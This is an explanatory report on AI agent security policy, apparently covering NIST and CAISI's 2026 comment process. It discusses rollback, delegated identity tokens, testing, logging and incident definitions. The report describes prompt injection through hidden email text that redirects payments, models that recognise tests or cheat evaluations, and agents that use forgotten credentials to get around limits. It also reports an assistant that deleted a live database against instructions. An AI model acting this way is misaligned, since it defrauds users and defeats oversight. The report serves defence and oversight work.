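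Mackoul reports that the computing researchers wanted NIST to explain what "human-in-the-loop" requires, a phrase that could describe either a careful reviewer or someone who approves prompts without reading them. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, emphasised logging, monitoring and the ability to intervene, according to a summary by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy.

Large companies may have too many agents to rely on human approval. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that businesses will deploy thousands of agents and reports that human approval, although common, is not always the recommended control.

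### Undoing an agent's actions

CAISI asked how far companies had got with undoing unwanted actions. The answer depends a great deal on the action. Hayum and colleagues contrast draft emails and pending code changes, which are easy to withdraw, with money transfers and deleted data.

A draft is reversible because it has not left the firm's own systems. Once the assistant sends the bank's messages to the attacker, the attacker has a copy that the bookkeeper can't delete. The bank may be able to recall a payment, but the attacker can move the money to another account within minutes, and the bookkeeper may not check until Friday.

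Cognition can save the complete state of a virtual machine, including its memory, running programs and files, and restore it later. Cognition built this so that an agent could pause and resume, but it can also return a machine to its state before an attack. Restoring the machine does not undo anything the agent did outside it.

Restoring an old state can cause new errors. Li and colleagues warn that recovery mechanisms may repeat actions or apply results to a situation that has changed. Suppose the assistant pays a genuine invoice at ten o'clock, reads the hostile email at eleven, and the bookkeeper then restores its memory from nine. This removes the attacker's false account number, but it also removes the note that the firm has paid the genuine invoice, so the assistant may pay it again. The check for repeated invoice numbers would prevent this only if the scaffold keeps its payment records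 separate from the assistant's memory.

Delaying an agent's actions is often a better safeguard than reversing them. The scaffold could hold every outgoing email for half an hour and release payments only at four in the afternoon, so that the bookkeeper can check both and cancel anything she doesn't recognise. Few suppliers would mind being paid a few hours later, but the half-hour delay might matter a lot to a customer with an urgent question.

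Hayum and colleagues also suggest that the agent generate several possible outputs before an action takes effect, and that the scaffold choose the least suspicious one. If they all look suspicious, that may be a sign that someone has compromised the agent. Each extra output adds to the cost of running the model.

Wallsten and Oh Lam list monitoring with rollback among the most frequent requests in the comments. Elastic, for instance, proposed a security centre that would isolate a suspicious agent and reverse its actions before the damage spread. These proposals give little indication of how often companies can already undo what an agent has done.

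### Patching

A model is harder to patch than conventional software, and Hayum and colleagues explain that the patch is also harder to verify. The fault may appear only on some runs, and even after retraining it is hard to show that the fix holds in other situations.

Suppose an email hijacks the assistant on 5% of tries. The developer retrains the model, and a tester sends the email 20 times without a hijack. If the retraining had no effect, the chance of this result would still be 0.95^20, or about 36%. The tester would need 59 tries in a row without a hijack to bring that chance below 5%, and even then would have tested only one wording of the attack.

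An update can also change behaviour that earlier tests had covered. The bookkeeper may have tried the assistant on a hundred old invoices before trusting it with real money, but those results may not hold after the developer replaces the model. The new model may resist injection better but misread credit notes, which the old one handled correctly. She could keep the old version for as long as the developer offers it, but she would miss the security improvements. The list of approved accounts and the $1,000 limit are outside the model, so they work the same after the update, but she has to retest everything she left to the model's judgment.

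## Agent identity and delegated authority: the comments and NIST's work through October 2026

The $1,000 limit and the list of approved accounts are in the bookkeeper's own scaffold, where the bank can't see them. If the assistant logs in with her password, the bank also can't tell whether she or the assistant made a payment, or whether she agreed to it.

The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) describes cases from its members' work in which private equity firms let assistants log in to email and document stores as one of the partners during takeover research. At insurance companies, agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The records then show a person doing the work, so an investigator can't tell from them whether the partner or the assistant sent a leaked document. The Foundation also reports that staff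 who manage logins often get days rather than months to connect an agent, and reusing an existing key is the quickest way to do it.

### Telling the terms apart

Identification distinguishes one agent from others, usually by a name or number. Authentication proves that whoever uses the name is entitled to it. Authorization determines what the agent may do. In delegation, a person gives an agent part of her authority, and the agent acts under its own name.

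The bookkeeper's assistant might be named "assistant-7" at the bank and authenticate by signing a message with a secret key. The bank could then be certain that it was dealing with assistant-7 and still refuse to let it pay anyone. If the bookkeeper delegates supplier payments to the assistant, the bank knows who is acting and for whom. If she gives it her password instead, the assistant impersonates her, and the bank doesn't know that the assistant is involved.

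### Paying an invoice with a shared password

Suppose the bookkeeper asks her assistant to pay the printing company's $480 invoice. The assistant reads the invoice and passes the job to a payment sub-agent, which calls the bank's payment service. If the agents share her password, the assistant takes it from its settings and gives it to the sub-agent, which logs in and sends the money.

The bank's log contains her name, the time, the amount and the recipient. The entry would be the same if she had made the payment herself, or if a thief had. Her scaffold may keep better records, but the bank has no reason to trust them, and an attacker who controls her computer could change them.

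The password also gives both agents far more access than they need. They could raise the payment limit or change the address where the bank sends warnings. If the payment agent misbehaves, she can stop it only by changing the password, which also cuts off the assistant and anything else that uses her login.

Many agents use an API key, a long string of characters that a program presents instead of a password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of 27 August 2026, explains that such a key does not show who is using it, usually gives broad access, and often ends up unprotected in configuration files and logs. The OpenID Foundation wants organisations to treat API keys as obsolete. In March, however, direct access to most language models, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, still required one, though a company could build a gateway to keep the key away from its agents.

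### The same payment with delegated tokens

OAuth is the usual standard for giving one program limited access to an account held elsewhere. An authorization server issues a token, a short digital record that the program presents instead of a password. Token exchange, an extension from 2020, lets a program trade one token for another that suits the next step. The request can include one token for the person and a second for the program that is acting for her. The payment could then go as follows:

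1. The bookkeeper logs in to the bank herself and approves a grant. Her assistant may pay the accounts on her list, up to $1,000 a day, until the end of the month. The assistant never sees her password.
2. The assistant authenticates with its own key. The bank's authorization server gives it a five-minute token that names her as the customer and the assistant as the party acting for her.
3. The payment agent sends the server the assistant's token together with its own credential.
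4. The server checks both against the grant and issues a new token. It names the bookkeeper, the payment agent that now acts for her and the assistant that acted before it. It permits one payment of $480 to the printing company and expires in five minutes.
5. The payment service checks the server's signature, the time, the amount and the recipient. It then makes the payment and records the token as used.

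| | Shared password | Delegated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Names in the bank's log | The bookkeeper | The bookkeeper, the assistant and the payment agent |
| Limits the bank can enforce | Those on her own account | One payment of $480 to the printing company, within five minutes |
| Cutting off the payment agent alone | Not possible | Revoke its credential |
| What a thief could do with it | Use the whole account until she changes the password | Pay the printing company |

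The tokens in this example are more precise than most real ones. OAuth permissions are often a single word, such as "payments". NIST mentions a newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that lets permissions include details such as an amount and a recipient.

Token exchange doesn't narrow permissions by itself. A server may issue a narrower token at each step, but the standard doesn't require this, so a badly configured server could pass the assistant's full authority on to the payment agent. The OpenID Foundation wants every handover to give the next agent less authority than the agent that called it.

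Long chains of agents are a weak point. The 2020 standard allows a token to list earlier agents, but only as background information. Under the standard, the payment service should base its decision only on the customer and the agent now acting, so it could log the assistant's part in the request but not refuse the payment because of it. According to the Foundation, the last service in a four-step chain may be able to identify only the final agent, not the person who started the chain. The OAuth working group is developing "transaction tokens" to carry this information through the whole chain, but in March few systems had implemented them.

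### Logs, revocation and stolen tokens

A token that disappears after five minutes leaves little for an investigator to examine. The Foundation therefore wants a record of who issued each token, which agent received it, which person or agent the authority came from, what the token allowed and where, and when it was valid. It also wants the record to show how each exchange narrowed the authority and whether the final service accepted the request. The bookkeeper could then trace the $480 payment back through both agents to the grant she approved.

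A service can check a token's signature without contacting the server that issued it. This is fast, but the service may accept a revoked token until it expires. The service can instead check with the issuing server every time, but then payments stop whenever that server is down. The Foundation recommends tokens that last minutes, combined with some form of live check. It has seen companies store agent tokens that last four months, which gives a thief about 35,000 times as long to use them as a five-minute token would.

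An agent that makes one payment a second could make 300 before a five-minute token expires, so the limits on amount and recipient matter as much as the expiry time.

An ordinary token works for anyone who holds it. NIST recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), which ties the token to a private key. The server puts a fingerprint of the agent's public key into the token, and the agent signs each request with the matching private key. Someone who has copied only the token can't produce the signature.

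### Why a valid credential doesn't stop a hijack

In the earlier example, the assistant read a line in black type saying that the printing company had changed banks. If the assistant believes it and requests a token to pay $480 to the attacker's account, the server refuses under the grant described above because the account is not on the list. If the bookkeeper had instead approved a more convenient grant, "supplier payments up to $1,000 a day", the request would pass every check and the bank would accurately record a payment that was a theft. This is because the request would come from the real assistant under a real grant, and the payment agent would sign it with the correct key.

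Better protection for the key would not have helped. The OpenID Foundation recommends keeping agents' credentials in secure hardware, which stops an attacker from copying a key. But an attacker who hijacks the agent can use the key without copying it, because the hardware signs whatever the agent submits.

*Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) makes a similar point about websites that agents visit. An identity system can show who is visiting a website, but the site's operator still has to decide whether to allow access. Several commenters on NIST's August post objected that an agent may change tools or direction after receiving permission, so its work can drift from what the user wanted even while every credential is valid.

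NIST adds that agents may look for ways around even strict limits, such as by exploiting a flaw or using forgotten credentials. If an old API key with full rights to the bank account is still in a file on the bookkeeper's computer, a narrow token does little to contain the assistant until she finds and cancels that key.

After the theft, separate identities do help. The bookkeeper can see that the request came through the assistant, revoke its access, and keep using her own account. But she approved the grant, not this use of it, so it is less clear whether the record shows that she authorized the payment. Security specialists want records that prevent a person from later denying something she did, a property called non-repudiation. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's summary, the Better Identity Coalition's comment to CAISI asked for a clear distinction between what the person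 intended and what the agent carried out, partly so that liability can be assigned. A token that names both the person and the agent makes the distinction possible, but doesn't settle who should bear the $480 loss.

### Proposals in the docket

The largest group of identity proposals, including Okta's, would give each agent its own identity. Twilio, a communications company, used the term "agentic identity". Wallsten and Oh Lam describe the common elements as unique credentials that others can verify, limited permissions, and revocation at machine speed. An employer could list its agents in the same directory as its staff, name a responsible owner for each agent, and remove an agent without changing any employee's account. Ericsson called agents "new insiders" and wanted to apply zero trust to them, which means checking every request, even those from inside the company's network.

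This works best where one organisation controls both the agents and the systems they use. The bookkeeper can't use a directory at her own firm to check whether a message really comes from the printing company's billing agent.

GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, proposed an Agent Name Service that ties agents' names to domains. Under such a scheme, the printing company could publish its billing agent's name and public key under its own domain. The bookkeeper's assistant could then check the signature on any message about new bank details, and the attacker's email would fail that check unless the attacker had also broken into the printing company's systems. But anyone can register a domain that differs from a real one by a letter, and a domain name shows only who controls an internet address, not whether the owner is honest or the agent has authority to act.

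The OpenID Foundation is more concerned with who should vouch for whom. It argues that many failures come from informal arrangements, such as manually updated lists of trusted partners. It proposes a "trust fabric", in which organisations accept a few trusted authorities, called trust anchors, that publish signed statements about others. If the printing company's agent presents a credential from an unfamiliar software company, the bookkeeper's scaffold could look for a statement from an authority, such as an industry body, that vouches for that company and limits the credentials it may issue. If any signature is invalid or the credential exceeds those limits, the scaffold should refuse it rather than fall back on an old key.

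The OpenID Foundation's main example of how to build this is its own standard, OpenID Federation, so it has a stake in the answer. It also points to cable modems. Manufacturers and network operators issue certificates for the devices, each modem checks the signature on new software before running it, and an operator can revoke keys across its whole network. This shows that a similar system can work on a large scale, but the comparison is imperfect because a modem running a given version of its software does much the same thing every day, whereas an agent may behave quite differently after someone edits its instructions.

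The Foundation accepts this and wants an agent's identity to include its "behavioral configuration". It distinguishes at least five identities in an agent system. For the bookkeeper's assistant, they would be the software product, the copy running this morning, its current instructions and context, the party that holds the credential, and the person for whom it acts. A bank that approved the product has not necessarily approved this copy with these instructions. But if every edit to the instructions created a new identity, the bookkeeper might need a new grant each time she added a sentence. The Foundation says it is still unresolved whether an updated agent keeps its identity.

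A company could combine these proposals by using a directory for its own agents, domain names to find other companies' agents, and trust anchors to decide whose credentials to accept. None of them helps a website much when an unknown visitor arrives. The Better Identity Coalition points out that existing bot-detection systems mostly try to block automation, not to recognise an agent that has a person's permission. An agent that identifies itself may therefore be more likely to be blocked than one that uses its user's login and appears to be human.

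### Where SP 800-63 falls short

NIST's existing identity guidelines, SP 800-63, explain how an organisation should establish who a person is and how strongly that person must authenticate. They define three levels of authentication strength. The second requires two different factors, such as a password and a phone, and the third also requires a key that nobody can copy from its device.

Wallsten and Oh Lam report a consensus among commenters that SP 800-63 is the right foundation but incomplete for agents. The OpenID Foundation says that the part on authentication, SP 800-63B, was written for human users and needs interpretation before it can be applied to agents. Two-factor authentication, for example, usually combines something a person knows with something she has or with a fingerprint. An agent has no fingerprint, and if the password it uses is stored in a file, another program may be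 able to read it. Requiring a second secret from the same file would add almost no protection.

Spruce Systems (2026), an identity software company, suggested borrowing heavily from the existing levels for humans. Agents would authenticate with cryptographic keys under a method designed for them, and NIST would map that method to the human levels. Where the situation requires it, the agent would also be clearly linked to a responsible person. The mapping would give buyers a familiar scale, but a high level would show only that the right agent had made a request. An attacker's email could still have prompted that request.

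Most identity frameworks are also designed for one person per session. The Foundation gives the example of an assistant in a Slack channel with twelve members who have different permissions. If only one member may see salaries, an assistant with every member's permissions could reveal them to the other eleven, while an assistant with only the permissions all twelve share couldn't answer the one person entitled to ask. The Foundation says current frameworks can't express either rule for combining permissions.

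### NIST's identity project

NIST had begun work on these questions before CAISI's comment period closed. On 5 February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products, published a concept paper and invited comments by email until 2 April. The paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), describes its questions as complementary to CAISI's but distinct. The NCCoE wanted to decide whether a demonstration project was feasible and what it should contain.

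The concept paper has separate questions on identification, authentication and authorization. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. They also ask whether a user may see the result when an agent combines data from several sources, as with the agent that worked out employees' salaries.

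Booth and colleagues planned to start with agents inside companies and government agencies, where the operator has more control. Possible examples were agents that help office staff, respond to security problems, or write and release software. They left agents from untrusted outside sources for a possible later stage. The first stage would therefore not cover the printing company's billing agent or much of what GoDaddy and the OpenID Foundation proposed for dealings between organisations.

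The paper favours existing standards over new ones. Besides OAuth, the candidates include SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities so they don't need stored passwords, and SCIM, which creates and removes accounts across several systems. The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, already relies on OAuth. The NCCoE plans to finish with a practice guide that includes working examples from its laboratory.

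The post of 27 August, by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, is the NCCoE's first public response to the feedback it had received. It warns against five practices: sharing credentials, using keys that last too long, giving agents broad access, running them under a user's local account, and relying too much on human approval. NIST also warns that agents that can ask their users for information during a task could use this ability to obtain a password and impersonate the user.

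NIST's main recommendation is to give each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates it. This is close to what Okta and the OpenID Foundation asked for in March. But Fisher and Galluzzo attribute the post's topics to comments on the concept paper and to other discussions with people in the field, not to CAISI's docket. Some organisations may have sent the same ideas in response to both the concept paper and the January request, so the resemblance doesn't show that the request influenced the post.

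Fisher and Galluzzo consider consumer agents the harder case, because a shop has little control over the agent a customer brings. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, was in the early stages of developing agent credentials bound to a user's identity. NIST expects people to keep sharing their passwords until the secure method is also the easy one.

The August post also referred companies to a draft on managing tokens. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations protect identity and access tokens from misuse and avoid exposing them to attackers.

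The second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, appeared on 27 October. Booth (2026) wrote it with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy. It moves from bad habits to the design of the systems that manage agents' identities. Fisher and Galluzzo had announced it as a post on the principles behind "durable agentic design", and their own post had already favoured several: a distinct identity for each agent, a link to the person or system behind it, credentials that expire with the task, authority that shrinks with each delegation, and sparing use of approval prompts.

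The demonstration was still at the planning stage in August. NIST said it would release blog posts, an online resource hub and formal publications, but gave no dates. Some of the standards it hopes to use are also unfinished. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the problem came up repeatedly at the Internet Engineering Task Force's meeting in San Francisco, in the groups on OAuth and on the identity of running programs, and in a session on tracing what agents do with delegated authority.

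Flanagan asks why anyone wants to identify agents, and how doing so affects the people they act for. A token that names the bookkeeper and both of her agents is useful to the bank, which already knows her. If her assistant presented a similar token to every website it visited, each site could record that she had sent it.

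## Testing, monitoring and incident reporting: proposals and obstacles

Before a bookkeeper connects an AI assistant to her bank account, she needs to know roughly how often it will pay the wrong account and how much she could lose. The model's developer can't tell her, because both depend on the tools, limits and approval prompts that someone else has built around the model. The Frontier Model Forum wrote that the model and the software around it each create risks that conventional security methods don't cover. Several commenters therefore wanted evaluators to test the whole agent system.

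### One model in two scaffolds

An assessment usually starts with threat modelling, which means working out what a system can reach, who might attack it and how a weakness could lead to harm. Mallah would first rate a system by how independently it acts, what authority it has, how much damage its actions could do and where it runs. The ratings would determine which tests it needs. A research assistant that can only read internal documents would need far fewer tests than a group of agents that can write to payment services.

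Suppose a model obeys one in 200 hostile emails, and the bookkeeper's firm receives ten of them a month. She should expect a successful hijack about every 20 months with either of these scaffolds:

- In the first, the assistant reads one folder of invoices and lists the payments due, and she enters them at the bank herself. A hijack puts a false account number on the list, where she has a chance to notice it.
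- In the second, the assistant reads the whole mailbox, writes to anyone and pays any account. A hijack could leak the firm's contracts and empty its bank account.

Although the model's attack success rate is 0.5% in both systems, most small firms could accept the first and hardly any should accept the second. In practice the rate would probably differ too, since *MemHarmBench* found that the scaffold affected attack success more than the model did.

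Mallah wants red teams to attack the system with its actual scaffold and tools connected. They would plant hostile text in every source the agent reads, give it contradictory instructions from different people, and see how it responds to requests for more access than it should have. They would also break parts of the system on purpose. For example, an assistant that normally pays correctly might pay twice if the bank's service times out after accepting the first payment.

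He also wants controls against cheating in evaluations, because models have searched for the answers or exploited flaws in how an evaluation was built. He considers scores without such controls invalid.

All this is expensive for a small firm, and a bank may not offer a test copy of its payment service. The Forum asked NIST to help enable adversarial testing in highly realistic environments and to develop repeatable ways to measure resistance to injection. Google asked for benchmarks specific to agents, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam. A benchmark could help the bookkeeper decide which products to try, but she would still have to test her own setup because the benchmark has its own tools and limits.

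### How reliable is reliable enough?

The Princeton researchers' target for critical infrastructure is a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999%, or from 100 failures down to one in every 100,000 actions. The table shows what several success rates mean for a 50-action task, and how many consecutive failure-free trials a tester would need to be 95% confident that an agent meets each rate. It assumes that failures are independent.

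| Success rate per action | Failures per 100,000 actions | Chance of a 50-action task without a failure | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,000 | 60.5% | about 300 |
| 99.9% | 100 | 95.1% | about 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 10 | 99.5% | about 30,000 |
| 99.999% | 1 | 99.95% | about 300,000 |

A target therefore needs to specify whether it applies to each action or each task, because an agent that gets 99.9% of its actions right may still fail one long task in twenty. The strictest target is also very hard to verify, because 300,000 trials at one a minute would take about seven months, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

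In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and four colleagues, all at Princeton, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, one with 165 research and file-handling tasks and one with 26 airline customer service tasks. They ran each task five times, then reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability improved only a little. Most models handled failing tools well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded.

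One of their measures shows why accuracy alone can mislead. If *p* is an agent's success rate on repeated runs of one task, its consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

and the overall score is the average across tasks. An agent that always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time on every task scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. Both have 60% accuracy, but the bookkeeper could learn which jobs to keep away from the first agent, and she could never rely on the second for anything.

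Rabanser and colleagues keep safety violations out of the overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. On the airline tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. They also argue that how reliable an agent must be depends on whether a person checks its work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

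The study used only one scaffold for each benchmark, its newest models (GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7) are no longer the latest, and five runs per task are far too few to distinguish 99.9% reliability from 99%. Rabanser and colleagues also left out deliberate attacks, which matters a great deal for security. An agent might mishandle only one in 100,000 ordinary invoices but obey a certain hidden sentence every time. An attacker who found that sentence would use it in every email, so the firm needs hijacking tests as well as a reliability figure.

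### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research asked NIST to support methods for dealing with evaluation awareness, since a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. For example, an agent that would leak data on 1% of real tasks, but recognises 95% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, would leak in about one test in 2,000 instead of one in 100. Testers who ran 500 tests would have a 78% chance of seeing no leak, compared with less than 1% if the agent recognised none of the tests.

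Evaluation awareness mainly weakens the evidence from passed tests, so Mallah goes too far in concluding that no result is valid unless the testers have controlled for it. If an agent forwards the bank's messages during a test, the weakness is real whether or not the agent recognised the test. Evaluation awareness also makes no difference to a payment limit in ordinary software, which testers can check without relying on the model's behaviour.

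Testers can make tests harder for an agent to recognise by using realistic mail, files and delays, but they can't let it steal real money. Mallah suggests comparing an agent's behaviour with and without apparent monitoring. Apollo argued in May 2026 that outside evaluators also need white-box access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings as well as its output. To grant this access, a developer would have to trust the evaluators with some of its most valuable secrets.

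### NIST's proof about guardrails

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof by one of its senior scientists, Apostol Vassilev, which *IEEE Security & Privacy* had published in May. According to NIST, the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The agency concluded that companies should continuously monitor and update their systems instead of treating AI security as a one-time job.

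Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, the preprint, starts with a policy that blocks some prompts and lets others through. He assumes that every check is a computation, and at first that prompts can be of any length and computing power is unlimited. A "checker" accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. The set of blocked prompts is infinite, he argues, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding a harmless sentence. The main argument then has four steps:

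1. Choose a large number *n*. For a blocked prompt *x*, consider the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits".
2. There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for at least one of them. A program could then try every blocked prompt with every possible proof until the checker accepted one, and output that prompt.
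4. This program can be very short, because *n* is the only part of it that grows. (Writing down the number one million takes just 20 bits.) For a large enough *n*, a program shorter than *n* bits would output a prompt that no such program can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement.

The argument adapts a 1974 result by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which is a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The argument shows that a checker will miss some truths about the length of programs. These truths are unrelated to whether a prompt is harmful, and they concern prompts that the policy already blocks. Vassilev also states that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but he doesn't derive this from the theorem.

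NIST's claim can't follow from Vassilev's theorem alone. A filter that blocked every prompt would meet all of the theorem's assumptions, yet no attack would get through. To rule out such useless filters, a proof of NIST's claim would also need to assume that the system accepts a wide range of legitimate requests, and then show that some harmful ones must get in with them.

Vassilev gives a second version for real models, which accept prompts of limited length. The number of possible prompts is finite, so a complete list could in principle classify each one correctly. Nobody could write such a list, because 26 letters and a space can form more than 10^143 texts of just 100 characters. This is a good reason to think testing will always miss something, but the limit is practical and doesn't depend on Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

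The theorem also can't show that updating guardrails helps. An updated set is still finite, so any limit on the old set also applies to the new one. Vassilev argues on practical grounds that new rules make attackers' work harder, because prompts that beat the old rules may fail against the new ones. He says that adding rules against newly discovered attacks "may be effective".

NIST's advice has better experimental support. CAISI's new attacks raised the success rate against an unchanged model from 11% to 81%, which is a strong reason to keep looking for attacks after release. Vassilev recommends constant red-teaming, regular updates, and preparations to limit damage and recover quickly. He hopes to make new attacks too expensive for attackers to find. Preparing for damage and recovery matters most if one expects some attacks to succeed anyway.

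His conclusion is also too broad when applied to actions, because he counts approval steps and rules in ordinary software as guardrails. If every payment must go to an account on the bookkeeper's approved list, and only she can change the list, no wording in an email will get an unlisted account paid.

### What model developers should disclose

The bookkeeper can test her own assistant by attacking it, but she can't see how the developer trained the model or which attacks the developer knows about. Mallah proposes an "AI bill of materials" for every agent system, modelled on the lists of software components that some federal buyers require. It would name the model, scaffold, tools and outside agents, with their origins, versions and known vulnerabilities. If someone found a flaw in a mail tool, the bookkeeper could check immediately whether her assistant used it.

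A list of parts would not show how they behave together. That would require test results detailed enough to interpret, including which scaffold the testers used, how many attempts they allowed and whether any extra safeguards were on. CRA (2026), the computing researchers' letter, also asks NIST to define what documentation for coding agents should contain about an agent's limitations, the origin of its contributions and the changes it has made.

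Public documentation falls far short of this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), which was attached to one of the comments on the notice, examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It looked for eight kinds of information about safety and evaluation for each agent, or 240 items in all, and found nothing public for 135 of them. It found no results of internal safety tests for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had a system card about the agent rather than just the underlying model.

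Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with public information on all eight subjects. The agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had information on one each. The gaps were largest for business platforms, where 66% of the items were missing, compared with 44% for chat products. Unfortunately, these are also the platforms where responsibility is most divided. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for instance, run on OpenAI's models and are configured by HubSpot's customers, who can't inspect those models and may use the agents in ways HubSpot can't anticipate.

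A developer that publishes no test results may still have tested its agent thoroughly, and may share the results with large customers under a confidentiality agreement. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Their conclusion that voluntary reporting is insufficient seems fair for public information. A small firm without the bargaining power to demand a private report has to rely mostly on what developers publish.

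Disclosure can also help attackers, as NIST acknowledged in the notice. An overall success rate for attacks hidden in invoices helps the bookkeeper decide what to restrict and reveals little to an attacker. But an attacker could immediately use the exact text of a working attack, and sharing that text privately with thousands of developers who build on the model would not keep it secret for long.

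Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network were among those who wanted a shared database of AI vulnerabilities, similar to CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. Companies often announce a software flaw together with a patch, but a flaw in a model may have no reliable patch. An entry might therefore be more useful if it described the type of attack and the limits outside the model that contain it, but left out the text of a working attack.

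### What the logs must contain

Tests before release can't cover everything an agent will encounter, so commenters also called for monitoring agents in use. Mallah wants logs to record how an agent broke down its goal and which plans it considered, along with every tool call and messages between agents. Mallah also wants users to be able to read the logs, which should be tamper-evident, so that any change to an entry leaves a trace.

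After the false invoice, a bank statement would show only a payment of $480. To find out why the assistant made it, the bookkeeper would need:

- the email as the model received it, including the white text
- the model's output at each step and the resulting tool calls
- the result of each check in the scaffold
- any approval she gave, and exactly what the prompt displayed
- the versions of the model and its instructions at the time

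Such a record should also show who declared the intent that limits an agent's behaviour, a question the Foundation for American Innovation raised. Investigators should give more weight to tool calls than to logged plans, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its output.

Staufer and colleagues found that ten of the 30 agents showed detailed traces of their actions and reasoning. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. Websites often can't keep good records of agents' visits either. Six of the agents identified themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests so that a site could verify where they came from.

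Mallah argues that monitoring software for powerful agents must also be able to shut them down, since an alert to a person may come too late. If a hijacked agent makes one payment a second and the person on call takes ten minutes to respond, 600 payments will have gone out. But an attacker who learns what triggers an automatic shutdown can stop the agent at will. If the agent schedules a hospital's appointments, a shutdown could do more harm than a few wrong bookings.

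Apollo and Mallah differ somewhat on how to monitor agents. Apollo wants faster progress on AI monitoring, which it considers feasible and potentially very valuable for security. Mallah accepts AI supervisors only as a supplement to fixed rules, because an agent that can deceive people might also deceive another model. The two positions are compatible if ordinary software blocks known dangers and a model looks for unusual behaviour that the rules don't cover.

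### Privacy and the lack of standards

A complete log of the bookkeeper's assistant would contain salaries, contracts and password-reset links, so a thief would want it as much as the mailbox. Mallah thinks that privacy law should shape how companies monitor agents but not prevent them from doing it, and that user agreements should cover monitoring. The bookkeeper can sign such an agreement, but the supplier whose email ends up in the log has not signed one and may not know that an AI read the email.

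One compromise would be to keep amounts, account numbers and tool calls for a year, and the full text of messages in encrypted form for a month. This would reduce the data that could be stolen in a breach, but an investigator who first heard of the theft after six weeks could no longer read the hidden paragraph. Automatically masking names and numbers would have a similar drawback, because it would hide the false account number, which is the most important evidence.

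Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Partnership on AI, the software company Splunk and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said standards for logging and observing agents are underdeveloped. Part of the difficulty is agreeing on what to record. A conventional log entry describes an event such as a login, whereas an agent's "step" might be a tool call, a paragraph of reasoning or a whole task given to another agent. If two companies define a step differently, an investigator can't easily combine their records.

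Mallah distinguishes practices that companies know but neglect from problems that nobody has solved. Audit logs are an old idea, and he blames their absence from consumer products on poor implementation. He says no validated method exists for detecting harmful coordination among many agents. A standard for audit logs could come fairly quickly, but one for detecting such coordination would be premature.

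### When an authorized agent causes the harm

Even with perfect logs, a company has to decide whether an event was a security incident. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Microsoft and Anthropic both told NIST that existing definitions of an incident don't fit cases where an authorized agent causes harm. The companies were referring to the definitions in FISMA, the main law on the security of federal computer systems, and SP 800-61, NIST's guide to incident response.

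FISMA defines an incident as an event that either endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system "without lawful authority", or violates the law or the organisation's security or acceptable use policies. The first part of the definition works well for an intruder with a stolen password but fits an agent poorly, because the agent's operator gave it the access it used.

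The white paragraph is still fairly easy to classify, since the attacker had no authority to redirect the payment. The agent that deleted 445 emails instead of 5 is harder to classify. The deletion reduced availability, but the user had given the agent access to the mailbox and asked it to delete messages. The agent that worked out employees' salaries is also harder to classify, because it had permission to read every file.

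Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. This would meet the second part of the definition only if those instructions counted as security policy. One company might write its agents' limits into its policies and record such a loss as an incident, while another might call it a software fault. Any statistics based on their reports would be hard to compare.

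How a firm labels the loss also affects its response. If it treats the loss as a fault, its engineers may restart the agent and restore the data, destroying evidence of an injection nobody suspected. In the slides for its May workshop, NIST asked whether its existing guidance was sufficient and proposed one line of work on attacks against AI and another on misuse and malfunction. That division makes sense for writing guidance, but in the first hours after a bad payment the bookkeeper may not know whether an attacker was involved.

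In an abstract for the same workshop (NIST, 2026), Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services argued that every phase of incident response needs rethinking when the target of an attack is a model or an autonomous agent. For example, changing a stolen password does not remove a false account number from an agent's memory.

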